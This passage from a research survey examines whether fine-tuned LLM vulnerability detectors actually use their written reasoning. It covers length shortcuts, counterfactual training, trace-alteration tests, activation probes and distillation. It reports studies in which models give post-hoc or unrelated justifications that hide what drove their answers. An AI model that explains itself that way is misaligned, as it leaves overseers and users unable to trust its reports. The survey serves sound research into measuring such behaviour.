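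One of their examples is a function that reads ZIP files in the SerenityOS operating system. The vulnerable version leaves the file signature out of its buffer-length check and doesn't check the lengths of two other fields. The fix adds the missing checks. CodeBERT flagged the fixed version as vulnerable but not the vulnerable one. When the researchers added meaningless comments as long as the fix to the vulnerable version, CodeBERT flagged it too.

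Bian and colleagues use the term *fix reversal* for cases where a model gives the fixed version of a function a higher probability of being vulnerable than the vulnerable version. Their measure, PairRank, is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Random ordering would score 50%. On 564 test pairs from the PrimeVul dataset, the four models scored between 41.9% and 45.6%. CodeBERT scored only 25.8% on pairs where the fix made the function more than 15% longer.

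The training data encourage this behaviour. Only 0.27% of functions in the shortest fifth of PrimeVul's training set are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest fifth. In 81.1% of the training pairs, the fix makes the function longer. A rule that ranks functions by length alone gets a ROC-AUC of 0.813, close to CodeBERT's 0.836, but a PairRank of 13.6%.

To separate length from content, the researchers split the difference between the two versions into two parts. Let $s(c, L)$ be the detector's probability for content $c$ at length $L$, with $v$ for the vulnerable version and $f$ for the fixed one:

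$$s(c_v, L_v) - s(c_f, L_f) = \underbrace{s(c_v, L_f) - s(c_f, L_f)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{s(c_v, L_v) - s(c_v, L_f)}_{\text{length}}$$

In an invented example, a detector scores the vulnerable version 0.40, the fixed version 0.46, and the vulnerable version padded to the fixed version's length 0.55. The content part is 0.55 − 0.46 = +0.09, so the detector responds correctly to the fix. The length part is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15, which outweighs the content part, so the fixed version scores higher than the unpadded vulnerable version.

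The researchers tested the effect of length on 133 pairs in which the fix made the function longer. They padded the vulnerable version with unrelated comments from real code until both versions had the same length. CodeBERT's PairRank rose from 12% to 83%, but UniXcoder's rose only from 28% to 49%, so matching the lengths did not show that every detector recognised the fix. Fix reversal was more severe in these pairs than in the full test set, and the size of the improvement may not hold elsewhere.

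The type of padding also had a large effect. At equal length, CodeBERT scored 83% with real comments, 71% with unused variables, 51% with comments written by a language model and 28% with comments made only of hyphens, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The cited-flaw test could use comments of equal length as a control edit, but if a study used only one type of padding, its result could depend heavily on which type it chose.

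Part of the problem is that CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function. Among vulnerable training functions longer than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lie entirely beyond that point, so they can't affect the verdict. Larger language models can usually read much more. It isn't known whether the ones fine-tuned to explain their verdicts share the length shortcut.

### Training the verdict to follow the fix

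Bian and colleagues' remedy, CFVul, uses patched pairs as counterfactuals, which show what the same function looks like with the flaw removed. It reads long functions in overlapping windows so that no fix goes unseen. During training, it adds a penalty based on the detector's raw scores for the two versions, $f_v$ and $f_f$:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(f_v - f_f)}\right)$$

The penalty is about 0.31 if the vulnerable version scores one unit higher than the fixed one, and about 1.31 if it scores one unit lower. CFVul also receives the function's length as a separate input. At test time, it replaces the true length with each of a fixed set of reference lengths and averages the results, so this input no longer favours long functions.

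CFVul raised CodeBERT's PairRank from 41.9% to 59.4%, which still left about four in ten pairs in the wrong order. The share of vulnerable functions the detector caught fell from 29.6% to 20.9%, partly because length helps predict which functions are vulnerable in this dataset. A stronger penalty raised PairRank to 64.3% but made the detector worse at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones of similar length.

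Bian and colleagues attribute the gain to a weaker length shortcut rather than a better grasp of the fixes. With real comments as padding, CFVul scored 80% at equal length and ordinary CodeBERT 83%, which supports this explanation. With hyphens as padding, the scores were 71% and 28%, so the conclusion again depends partly on the type of padding.

Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, take a different approach to the same kind of data. Their method also starts from CodeBERT, which turns each function into a list of numbers. Training penalises the model when a vulnerable function and a safe one have similar lists. For two functions with similarity $u$, the penalty is

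$$w \log\left(1 + e^{(u - m)/\tau}\right)$$

where $m$ is the similarity at which the penalty starts to grow quickly and $\tau$ controls how sharply it does so. The weight $w$ is 1 for unrelated functions and larger for a patched pair, so the model gains most by separating a function from its own fix. On pairs from the Linux kernel, accuracy at distinguishing the two versions rose to 32.6%, from 20.6% for the best earlier method they reproduced. It was also the most accurate of the reproduced models on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. But it still failed on about two-thirds of the main test pairs.

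*VISION* (2025) adds counterfactual examples to the training data, such as a vulnerable variant of a harmless function, to stop the detector from relying on features that merely tend to occur with vulnerabilities. It tests different mixtures of original and counterfactual code. It also displays scores that estimate how much each token contributed to the prediction. These scores are a kind of explanation, but they come from analyzing the detector, not from reasons written by a language model.

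CFVul, PatchCon and VISION all try to make the verdict depend on the flaw. None of them trains a model to write explanations, so they can't make the verdict depend on one. A detector trained this way could pass its verdicts to a separate model for explanation, as iAudit does. The explanation for `store` could then cite the `memcpy` as the flaw, even if the detector correctly changed its verdict when someone fixed the length check.

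## Does the verdict change when the explanation itself is altered?

Researchers can also leave the code alone and alter the reasoning trace, which tests directly whether the trace is decorative.

No published study seems to have altered a vulnerability detector's explanation to see whether the verdict changes, whether or not the detector was fine-tuned. Two limited searches of preprints found none, but they could have missed one. Hu and colleagues planted errors in detectors' records, but only to see whether their auditor would catch them. Lu and colleagues edited the code rather than the trace. The evidence so far comes from general models answering other kinds of questions.

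### Measuring the effect of a trace

Let $r$ be the model's own trace for the code $x$, $r'$ an altered trace, and $y$ the verdict the model gave after $r$. The effect of the alteration is

$$\Delta = p(y \mid x, r) - p(y \mid x, r')$$

Like the probability shift in the image experiments, this can reveal an influence even when the verdict stays the same. A decorative trace has an effect near zero for every alteration. A negative effect means the alteration made the model more confident in its verdict.

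Probabilities close to 1 can hide an effect. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009, but the log-odds drop by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupt one step of the trace and report how much this reduces the margin between the model's scores for the right answer and the strongest rival. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B lost 84.3% of its margin and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 20.6%. Gemma 2 9B answered 99% of the puzzles correctly, yet its margin grew by 52.5% when a step was corrupted. The researchers also cut off everything after the corrupted step, so the figures may combine the effects of the error and the missing steps.

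### Five ways to alter a trace

Most of these tests originated in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested four alterations on a general assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Later studies also replace the whole reasoning trace with a new one.

Suppose a detector writes this trace for the `store` function and then answers "vulnerable":

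1. `buf` has 64 bytes.
2. `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into `buf`.
3. Nothing limits `len` before the copy.
4. The copy can therefore write past the end of `buf`.

Cutting the reasoning trace short shows when the model settles on a verdict. The detector has to answer after seeing no steps, then step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on. If the verdict becomes "vulnerable" only after step 3, the model had not settled on it earlier, so the reasoning was not added after the fact. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

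Inserting an error tests whether the model uses the content of a step. Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, then had the original model continue from that sentence. Averaged over all positions of the mistake, this changed roughly 52% of answers on the algebra problems and 7% on the easiest science questions. A changed answer shows that the model does not ignore its trace. In the `store` trace, step 3 is already false, so the equivalent edit is to correct it to "The function rejects any `len` above 64 before the copy." If the verdict depends on step 3, it should change to "safe", unless the model goes on to find the real one-byte overflow.

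Paraphrasing changes the wording of an explanation but keeps its meaning. If the answer stays the same, the model is not relying on information hidden in the phrasing, which a reader could not see. Lanham and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with paraphrased traces. But *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that paraphrasing made newer reasoning models less accurate. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which seem to help these models catch mistakes. A paraphrase may therefore be a poor control edit for a detector trained on long reasoning traces.

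Replacing the trace with filler, such as a row of dots, tests whether the trace helps only because its extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues found that filler did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against this. Filler also tests whether the answer depends on the trace at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and classes the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces only the steps after a given point, which shows where the remaining steps stop affecting the answer.

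Replacing the model's reasoning trace with one that argues for the opposite verdict tests whether that argument can override the model's usual answer. If the verdict changes to match the new trace, the model had not irrevocably fixed its answer in advance.

Passing all five tests would not prove that a trace is faithful. Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, and that there may be other explanations their tests don't cover.

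### Swapping traces between patched pairs

Patched pairs are a convenient source of traces to force in. In a twin swap, the detector judges the patched function with the trace it wrote for the vulnerable version, and vice versa. The same model wrote both traces about nearly identical code, so neither looks very out of place.

For the vulnerable version of `store`, the explanation consists of steps 1 to 3 above. For the patched version, the detector might write that the function rejects any `len` of 64 or more, so `memcpy` copies at most 63 bytes and the final zero is written no further than `buf[63]`. Step 4 and any similar conclusion must be removed, because the model could copy its verdict from them without using the reasoning.

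The table gives invented probabilities that three detectors will answer "vulnerable". The first detector's verdict depends on its trace. The other two write traces that don't affect their verdicts. One of them relies on the real overflow, and the other on surface features such as the presence of `memcpy`.

| Code | Trace written for | Depends on trace | Decorative, real overflow | Decorative, surface features |
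|---|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | vulnerable version | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| vulnerable | patched version | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| patched | vulnerable version | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| patched | patched version | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The trace effect is the average change from swapping the trace while the code stays the same. For the first detector it is

$$\frac{(0.95 - 0.09) + (0.91 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.86$$

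The code effect is the average change from swapping the code while the trace stays the same:

$$\frac{(0.95 - 0.91) + (0.09 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.04$$

The trace effect is 0.04 and the code effect is 0.86 for the detector that reacts to the real overflow. Both effects are zero for the detector that reacts to surface features. A large trace effect shows that the verdict depends on something in the trace, but it doesn't show which claim matters. Researchers would have to change step 3 alone to find out whether the verdict depends on the missing length check.

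Step 3 of the `memcpy` trace is false for both versions of the function. If the detector answers "vulnerable" with this trace on the original code and "safe" with the same trace on the patched code, its verdict must depend on the changed length check, which the trace does not mention, and not simply on rejecting a claim that the patch made false.

The swap needs two traces that support opposite verdicts, but fine-tuned detectors often flag both versions of a function as vulnerable. Researchers could sample several traces for each function until they have one supporting each verdict. This may only work for pairs where the detector was already unsure, and those pairs may not represent its usual behaviour.

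### Answers settled before the trace

Another approach looks inside the model before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five general models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with yes-or-no answers. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers that represent the text so far, at the last token before the trace. They then subtracted the average for questions that ended in "no" from the average for questions that ended in "yes":

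$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

This gives a direction, and the more closely a new question's activations align with it, the more likely the final answer should be "yes". The researchers scored these predictions by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In separate tests on 50 correct answers per model and task, they replaced the trace with dots or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

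| Task | ROC-AUC before the trace | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results show that one test is not enough. The models usually reached the same answers without the trace, but a misleading trace still changed most of those answers. A twin swap could likewise show a large trace effect in a detector that would give the same verdicts with no trace.

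Cox and colleagues treat the results with dots as direct evidence that the models form their answers before the trace. The logic task casts some doubt on this, because the activations predicted its answers least well, yet removing the trace changed at most 20% of them. A model may work out the answer from the question only when it has to respond.

Adding a multiple of the direction $w$ to the activations while the model wrote often reversed its answer, and did so more often than adding an equally large random direction. In one example, a model that had correctly judged a statement about Lionel Messi changed its answer and wrote that he is a basketball player. A vulnerability detector might similarly settle on "vulnerable" and then invent a missing length check.

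Only some of the reversed answers had such made-up support. Among 200 of their traces that the researchers later rechecked, an automatic judge had originally classed 47 as having false premises that supported the new answer, 40 as having true premises that didn't support it, and 108 as having false premises that didn't support it either. The researchers also kept adding $w$ while the model wrote its answer, so $w$ may have reversed some answers directly rather than through the trace.

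The method worked less well on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The activations predicted its answers well only for anachronisms, and adding $w$ had a negligible effect compared with adding a random direction. A detector built on such a model might decide more of its verdicts during its reasoning trace.

### Traces matter more on harder tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a trace has more influence on harder tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could carry on as if nothing had changed, point out the error and correct it, or follow the error to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

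| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without alteration was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three sets, so it followed errors more often where it was less accurate. Llama shows the same pattern. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, followed fewer errors overall and fits the pattern less closely.

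The size of the difference is less certain. A model is more likely to fail on a hard question after any disturbance, whether or not it uses the altered step. Jia and Mu found that words from the inserted text reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which suggests that the models did use it. But faulty scoring produced some of the apparent errors. In a random sample that two people labelled, Gemma followed the error in 24% of cases on the hard reasoning tasks, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The rates for exam questions and school mathematics were 15% and 0%, so the three kinds of task stayed in the same order.

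The kind of error also matters, although the researchers estimate that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains. On a set of long arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements in words. A test on a detector should therefore alter a value the verdict would have to be calculated from, such as the buffer size or the largest permitted length. Inserting a confident but vague claim that the code is safe could make the verdict seem to depend less on the trace than it does.

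### Forced traces in reasoning models

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 items from seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and legal questions. For each item, another model, o3, wrote a plausible but flawed argument, which the researchers placed at the start of the tested model's trace. They kept only cases where this argument and the model's original trace supported different answers.

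The researchers counted a result as faithful if the original trace and answer agreed, the output after the forced argument was coherent, and the argument changed either the model's later reasoning or its answer. An output that rejected the argument counted as coherent only if it identified the flaw. By this standard, 49.7% of results were unfaithful.

Most failures came from incoherent output after the forced argument, and fewer came from the argument having no effect, so the result doesn't mean that half the traces had no influence. Writing code had the lowest faithfulness score, at 24.2%, compared with 70.2% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that tasks with strict rules push models to repair errors, often without mentioning it. Vulnerability detection also depends on strict rules, so a detector might score poorly for the same reason, although judging code is a different task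 from writing it.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models questions with no right answer, so the models had no error to correct. The questions asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models almost always included one expected item, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace that told the model to leave that item out and gave either an extreme reason ("I hate humans") or a plausible one. The share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%.

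When asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was extreme and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they usually gave an unrelated justification, such as aiming for a range of scientific fields. So even when a trace drives an answer, an explanation written afterwards may not mention the reason. This matters for detectors that reason first and then write a separate report for the user.

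These disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question when an answer had changed, but they also count all 30,000 answers with an inserted sentence. In 44% of DeepSeek-R1's answers with a plausible reason, the item was still on the list, so there was nothing to disclose. If they asked the question every time, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate among changed lists could be as high as 63%, rather than the reported 35%.

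### Would vulnerability detectors behave the same way?

There is good reason to expect that a detector's trace has little influence on its verdict. The verdict has only two possible values, like the answers in Cox and colleagues' tasks, and a detector can often predict it from a function's length, names or general purpose. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on patched pairs also did at least as well from the code alone as with traces.

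Verdicts may depend on explanations because finding some flaws requires a model to follow a value from an input through several branches to the place where the program uses it. This is more like long arithmetic or logical deduction than judging a statement about sports. The base models also seem able to follow their traces. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, followed most of the errors that Jia and Mu inserted into its traces on harder tasks.

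Vulnerability detection is hard, but that may not make detectors depend on their traces. Jia and Mu used only questions that the models had answered correctly, whereas many detectors do little better than guessing on patched pairs, so their correct verdicts may be luck. Lanham and colleagues found that dependence can be weak when a model is either too strong or too weak for a task. On six of their eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than larger or smaller models did. The researchers suspect that the smaller models could not yet make use of a trace.

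Most likely, verdicts on flaws visible in one line, such as a call to the unsafe C function `gets`, would mostly stay the same without the trace, while verdicts that require following data through a long function would change more often. Researchers could check this by grouping patched pairs by the number of steps between the input and the flaw, then measuring the effects of filler and the twin swap in each group. If the effects did not grow with the number of steps, the case that verdicts depend on the trace would be much weaker.

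### When it makes sense to ignore a trace

A forced trace is text that the model would probably not have written. If it contains a false claim and the model keeps its correct verdict, the model may have detected the error. A detector that ignores a false claim about a length check, for example, could be doing what its users want. Cox and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that was confident before it made a mistake may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake.

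von Recum and colleagues give this objection some support. They altered the traces of nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. The alterations ranged from paraphrases to invented facts and random characters. The models usually still reached the right answer, but recovering could more than triple the length of the trace. The extra text shows that the models reacted to the alteration, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean they ignored the trace.

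One response is to separate open corrections from silent ones, as Han and colleagues do, but this is difficult to automate. When Jia and Mu gave an automatic judge four sets of instructions, the share of continuations it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The two human annotators agreed with each other far more often, so a study of detectors would need people to read at least a sample of the traces.

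Jia and Mu also argue that unnatural insertions are worth testing for their own sake, because models increasingly work with text they did not write, such as the output of other tools. A detector might read a false warning from a conventional code scanner partway through its reasoning, so it matters whether that warning could change the verdict, even if the detector rarely makes such a mistake itself.

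Two kinds of alteration avoid most of the objection when studying how a detector uses its own reasoning. One is to correct a false step instead of adding one, as with step 3 in the `store` trace. A model that then keeps its old verdict is not resisting an error, although it might still have found the real overflow.

Researchers can also use only traces that the detector writes naturally. They sample perhaps 20 traces for the same function, remove the conclusions, and measure the probability the detector assigns to "vulnerable" after each one. If the detector reports a missing check in some traces and finds the code safe in others, but the probability stays at 0.95 throughout, the verdict for that function doesn't depend on the trace. If all 20 traces contain the same argument, this version of the test can't show whether the verdict depends on it.

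## Do fine-tuned models copy their teachers' reasoning without using it?

Some fine-tuned models probably do copy their teachers' reasoning without using it, at least on familiar kinds of code, but no published experiment on vulnerability detectors seems to have shown this directly. Researchers have compared student models trained with and without reasoning traces, which shows whether training on traces helps but not whether a student's verdict depends on the trace it writes.

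### How a student could learn a decorative trace

Suppose a teacher model receives the `store` function with the label "vulnerable" and has to write a trace that ends in that label. It only needs to give a plausible reason, not find the real overflow, so it writes that nothing limits `len` before the `memcpy`.

The student then trains on thousands of such traces. For example, 80% of the training functions that copy data into a fixed-size buffer might be labeled "vulnerable", with the teacher always giving a missing length check as the reason. A student that writes "no length check" for every such copy will match the teacher on 80% of these functions without ever checking whether the code has one. It can then predict the verdict from either that sentence or the surface features that prompted it.

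If the student bases its verdict on surface features, the trace doesn't affect the verdict. If it bases its verdict on the stated reason, a twin swap would show a large trace effect, and the explanation would be faithful in the causal sense, even though the student never checked the reason against the code. The cited-flaw test could reveal that the student hadn't done so, because it would probably still write "no length check" after someone had bounded the `memcpy`.

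### Traces written with the answer known

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model writes reasoning for an answer it has already seen. In the earlier notation, the teacher samples its reasoning from $p(r \mid x, y)$, but the student has to sample from $p(r \mid x)$ because it doesn't have the answer. They measured the answer's influence on a reasoning trace in three ways.

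Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, it is

$$\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

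Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the model's surprise at the answer that the trace removes, limited to values between 0 and 1. For a one-token answer it is

$$\frac{\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)}{-\log p(y \mid x)}$$

Peng and colleagues applied these measures to general questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, an obvious remedy, reduced lexical anchoring but increased trajectory anchoring, and models trained on the resulting traces performed worse. The researchers think the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it.

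Outlining first worked better. The model lists abstract steps, such as "planning" or "inference", then writes the trace from them. This lowered all three measures. In the strongest version, a teacher fine-tuned to work this way wrote the training traces, and its students scored up to 10 points higher than those trained with the instruction to hide the answer.

The measures would need changes to work for vulnerability detectors. A detector's prompt usually contains both possible verdicts, so the verdict has no distinctive words and its lexical anchoring is zero by definition. Probabilistic anchoring can't distinguish good reasoning from a leaked answer. If a trace raises the probability of "vulnerable" from 0.5 to 0.95, the score is about 93%, whether the overflow it describes is real or invented.

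Trajectory anchoring can miss the most important case, where the label reverses the teacher's claim. Suppose that without the label, the teacher has a 90% probability of writing that the length is "checked", and with the label, it has a 90% probability of writing "unchecked". The entropy is the same in both cases, so that token adds nothing to the score. A better measure for detectors would compare each word's probability with and without the label.

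Many detectors learn from traces of this kind. The teachers for R2Vul and for Huang and colleagues' models knew the labels. The student in *From SFT to RL* cited baseless CVE numbers, evidently copying a habit that made sense only for its teacher, which had read the vulnerability's description. Lu and colleagues' DAGVUL includes a filter against leaked answers.

In *VulnLLM-R*, by contrast, the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, don't see the label. Each analyses a function eight times, and *VulnLLM-R* keeps the shortest trace that reaches the right answer. If every attempt fails, the teachers try again with written advice about that type of weakness, such as how to check file paths. This produced about 30% more usable training data.

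Filtering by the final answer still keeps traces that reached the right answer by luck, especially for safe functions, where the teacher doesn't have to name a weakness type. A teacher that guessed "safe" or "vulnerable" at random would be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. The student's prompt also omits the written advice, so some training traces follow guidance that the student never sees.

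### What VulnLLM-R gained from traces

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in several ways. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the right weakness type. The training data included neither the unseen types nor any Java code.

| Training target | Python, all types | Python, unseen types | C, all types | C, unseen types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
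| Unfiltered traces from both teachers | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |
| Filtered, corrected and summarised traces | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |

In these figures, the label-only model does better on the full Python and C sets, which cover mostly familiar weakness types, although the paper presents the reasoning model as better overall. The reasoning model is clearly better on unseen types and on Java. This fits the idea that labels teach shortcuts that work only on familiar code, while traces teach something more general.

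The figures for unseen types need some caution because the Python test set has only 142 functions, and only 6 of its 24 weakness types are unseen. A model trained on labels alone may also rarely name a type missing from those labels. Describing a flaw first could make it easier to name correctly, which would show that the trace helps the model identify the type, but not that it determines whether the model judges the code vulnerable.

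The student did worse when trained on unfiltered traces than on labels alone in four of the five columns. The teachers often failed, so many of the unfiltered traces ended in wrong answers, and the student may simply have learned those answers. This comparison therefore can't show whether the reasoning mattered.

A student trained on unfiltered traces from both teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did better than students trained on traces from either one alone. The researchers say that the teachers reason differently and make different kinds of error, so mixing their traces balances false alarms against missed flaws. The student could achieve that balance by learning both ways of reasoning, or by learning only a more balanced mix of verdicts.

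In the last stage of training, the student learned from summaries of the traces. This improved its scores and made it about 80% more efficient at test time, with answers averaging 362 tokens. The researchers think shorter traces prevent the student from repeating itself or running out of space. They also give the verdict a larger share of the training loss, which could improve detection even if the student never used the traces to reach its verdicts.

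The researchers found that cutting the trace short at test time could improve results further. The verdict therefore doesn't always need the later part of the trace, though it may still depend on the earlier part. In the usual procedure, the model first analyses the function four times, and the weakness types it names become a list of candidates in the final prompt. Those candidates can influence the verdict even if the final trace never mentions them.

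One of its false alarms shows how hard copied reasoning is to recognise. The function calls `access` to check a file and then `fopen` to open it. According to the model's explanation, an attacker could swap the file between the two calls, a well-known type of flaw. The researchers say the file is probably in a protected system directory, where an ordinary user could not swap it, and they blame the error on missing context. But the model's explanation would fit almost any function that makes these two calls in this order, so the model may have reacted to the calls and reproduced a standard description.

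VulnLLM-R also outperformed both of its teachers, which copying their reasoning can't fully explain. The filter can explain it, because it gave the student information about the correct labels that the teachers did not have. The student may have used that information to learn from the teachers' best reasoning, or to learn which surface features go with each label.

### LLMVulExp copied clarity better than accuracy

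*Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* describes an older system, LLMVulExp. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write explanations for almost 50,000 vulnerable pieces of code, using prompts that included the label and details such as the weakness type or the developers' notes. They then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on the results, and trained another version on only the labels.

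The two versions performed about equally well. On SeVC, a dataset with four broad types of flaw, the version with explanations scored 80.1% and the label-only version 81.1%. On DiverseVul, which comes from real projects, both scored 74.8%. When every weakness type had equal weight, the version with explanations scored slightly higher on DiverseVul, 73.2% to 71.4%.

In the sample outputs, the label or flaw type comes before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced it. The comparison therefore tests only whether learning to explain changes what the model learns about detection, and doing so seems to have made little difference.

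The researchers also rated the explanations for clarity and accuracy. On DiverseVul, they judged 98.6% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 94.1% of the student's to be clear, and 94.1% of GPT-3.5's and 73.3% of the student's to be accurate. The student wrote almost as clearly as its teacher but was wrong much more often. Some of this gap in accuracy is unavoidable, since GPT-3.5 had seen the label and the student had not. GPT-3.5 itself rated 96.4% of the student's explanations as accurate, so it missed most of the inaccurate ones.

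On SeVC, the student's accuracy was 91.1%, close to the teacher's 93.1%, but one of the paper's examples suggests that the ratings were generous. The code uses `delete` on stack memory, which the program releases automatically. The student identified this mistake but recommended `free`, which is also wrong for stack memory. The researchers present the explanation as accurate, clear and useful.

### What these comparisons leave out

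A model trained on traces differs from a label-only model in two ways. It learned from more text, and it writes a trace before its verdict. To separate these effects, researchers would also have to test the trace-trained model without letting it write a trace. If $A$ is a performance score, then

$$A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{label}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{no trace}} - A_{\text{label}})}_{\text{effect of training}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{no trace}})}_{\text{effect of writing}}$$

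Here $A_{\text{no trace}}$ is the trace-trained model's score when it must answer immediately. VulnLLM-R's advantage on Java was 0.870 − 0.727 = 0.143. This advantage could come entirely from training, in which case the model would score just as well without writing a trace, or entirely from writing the trace.

A result that shows no gain is equally ambiguous. Training on traces might add 10 points while writing them at test time removes 10, so the total would stay the same even though the verdict depended on the trace. In Su and colleagues' study, the dementia predictions seem to have been worse partly because they depended on the model's own explanations. Huang and colleagues' comparison of detectors with and without traces is ambiguous in the same way.

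A model trained to write a reasoning trace may do badly without one simply because the format is unfamiliar, so comparing its performance with and without a trace doesn't isolate the effect of the trace's content. Researchers would still need to test filler and altered traces to find out what the model uses.

### Students that ignored their explanations

More direct evidence comes from question answering. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a teacher with 20 billion parameters and students with 3 billion, both small by current standards. The students answered multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, writing an explanation before each answer.

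To measure faithfulness, the researchers used a score called LAS, short for leakage-adjusted simulatability. They trained another model to predict the student's answer $y$, both with and without the explanation $r$:

$$\text{LAS} = \text{Acc}(x, r \to y) - \text{Acc}(x \to y)$$

If that model predicts 70% of the student's answers from the question alone and 90% with the explanation, LAS is 20 points. A high score means the explanation makes the student's answers easier to predict. A trace that always ends in "so the code is vulnerable" could score highly even if the student didn't use it to reach its verdict, so LAS in this form is closer to a measure of consistency between explanation and answer.

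The researchers also found stronger evidence by replacing half the tokens in the explanations at random and having the student answer again. When the student had learned from human-written explanations, its accuracy on one set of commonsense questions fell by only about 1.1 points, so it had largely ignored what it wrote. It was also slightly more accurate than the other students. This seems to be a clear case of a fine-tuned model learning to write explanations it barely uses.

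Students trained on the teacher's explanations were more sensitive to these edits, particularly when the teacher used contrastive decoding. In this method, the teacher is given the right answer and favours words that are more likely with that answer than with a wrong answer or no answer. In a human evaluation on yes-or-no questions, 63% of explanations supported the given answer when the teacher used wrong answers for contrast, compared with 48% under ordinary decoding.

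This complicates the case against traces written by a model that already knew the answer. Peng and colleagues found that traces are worse for training when the answer strongly influences them, whereas Wang and colleagues found that students depend more on explanations when trained on ones closely tied to the answer. These findings can both be true if the student learns to follow its explanations and then follows its own, worse explanations at test time, as the dementia models seem to have done.

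Wang and colleagues also trained students on explanations for wrong answers, with the wrong answer as the target. This made the students' answers depend more on their explanations, with similar accuracy. The training inputs marked whether each example was factual or counterfactual, so a student could have learned to follow explanations only when it saw the counterfactual marker. But accuracy also became more sensitive to edits of the explanations the students wrote themselves, which suggests that they relied on explanations at least in part without that marker too.

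Larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS scores. The researchers conclude that larger models are better at answering without their explanations. That is plausible, but the measure may exaggerate the effect. If a larger student's answers are easier to predict from the question alone, its explanations can't improve the prediction as much, so its LAS score is lower even if it uses its explanations as much as a smaller student does.

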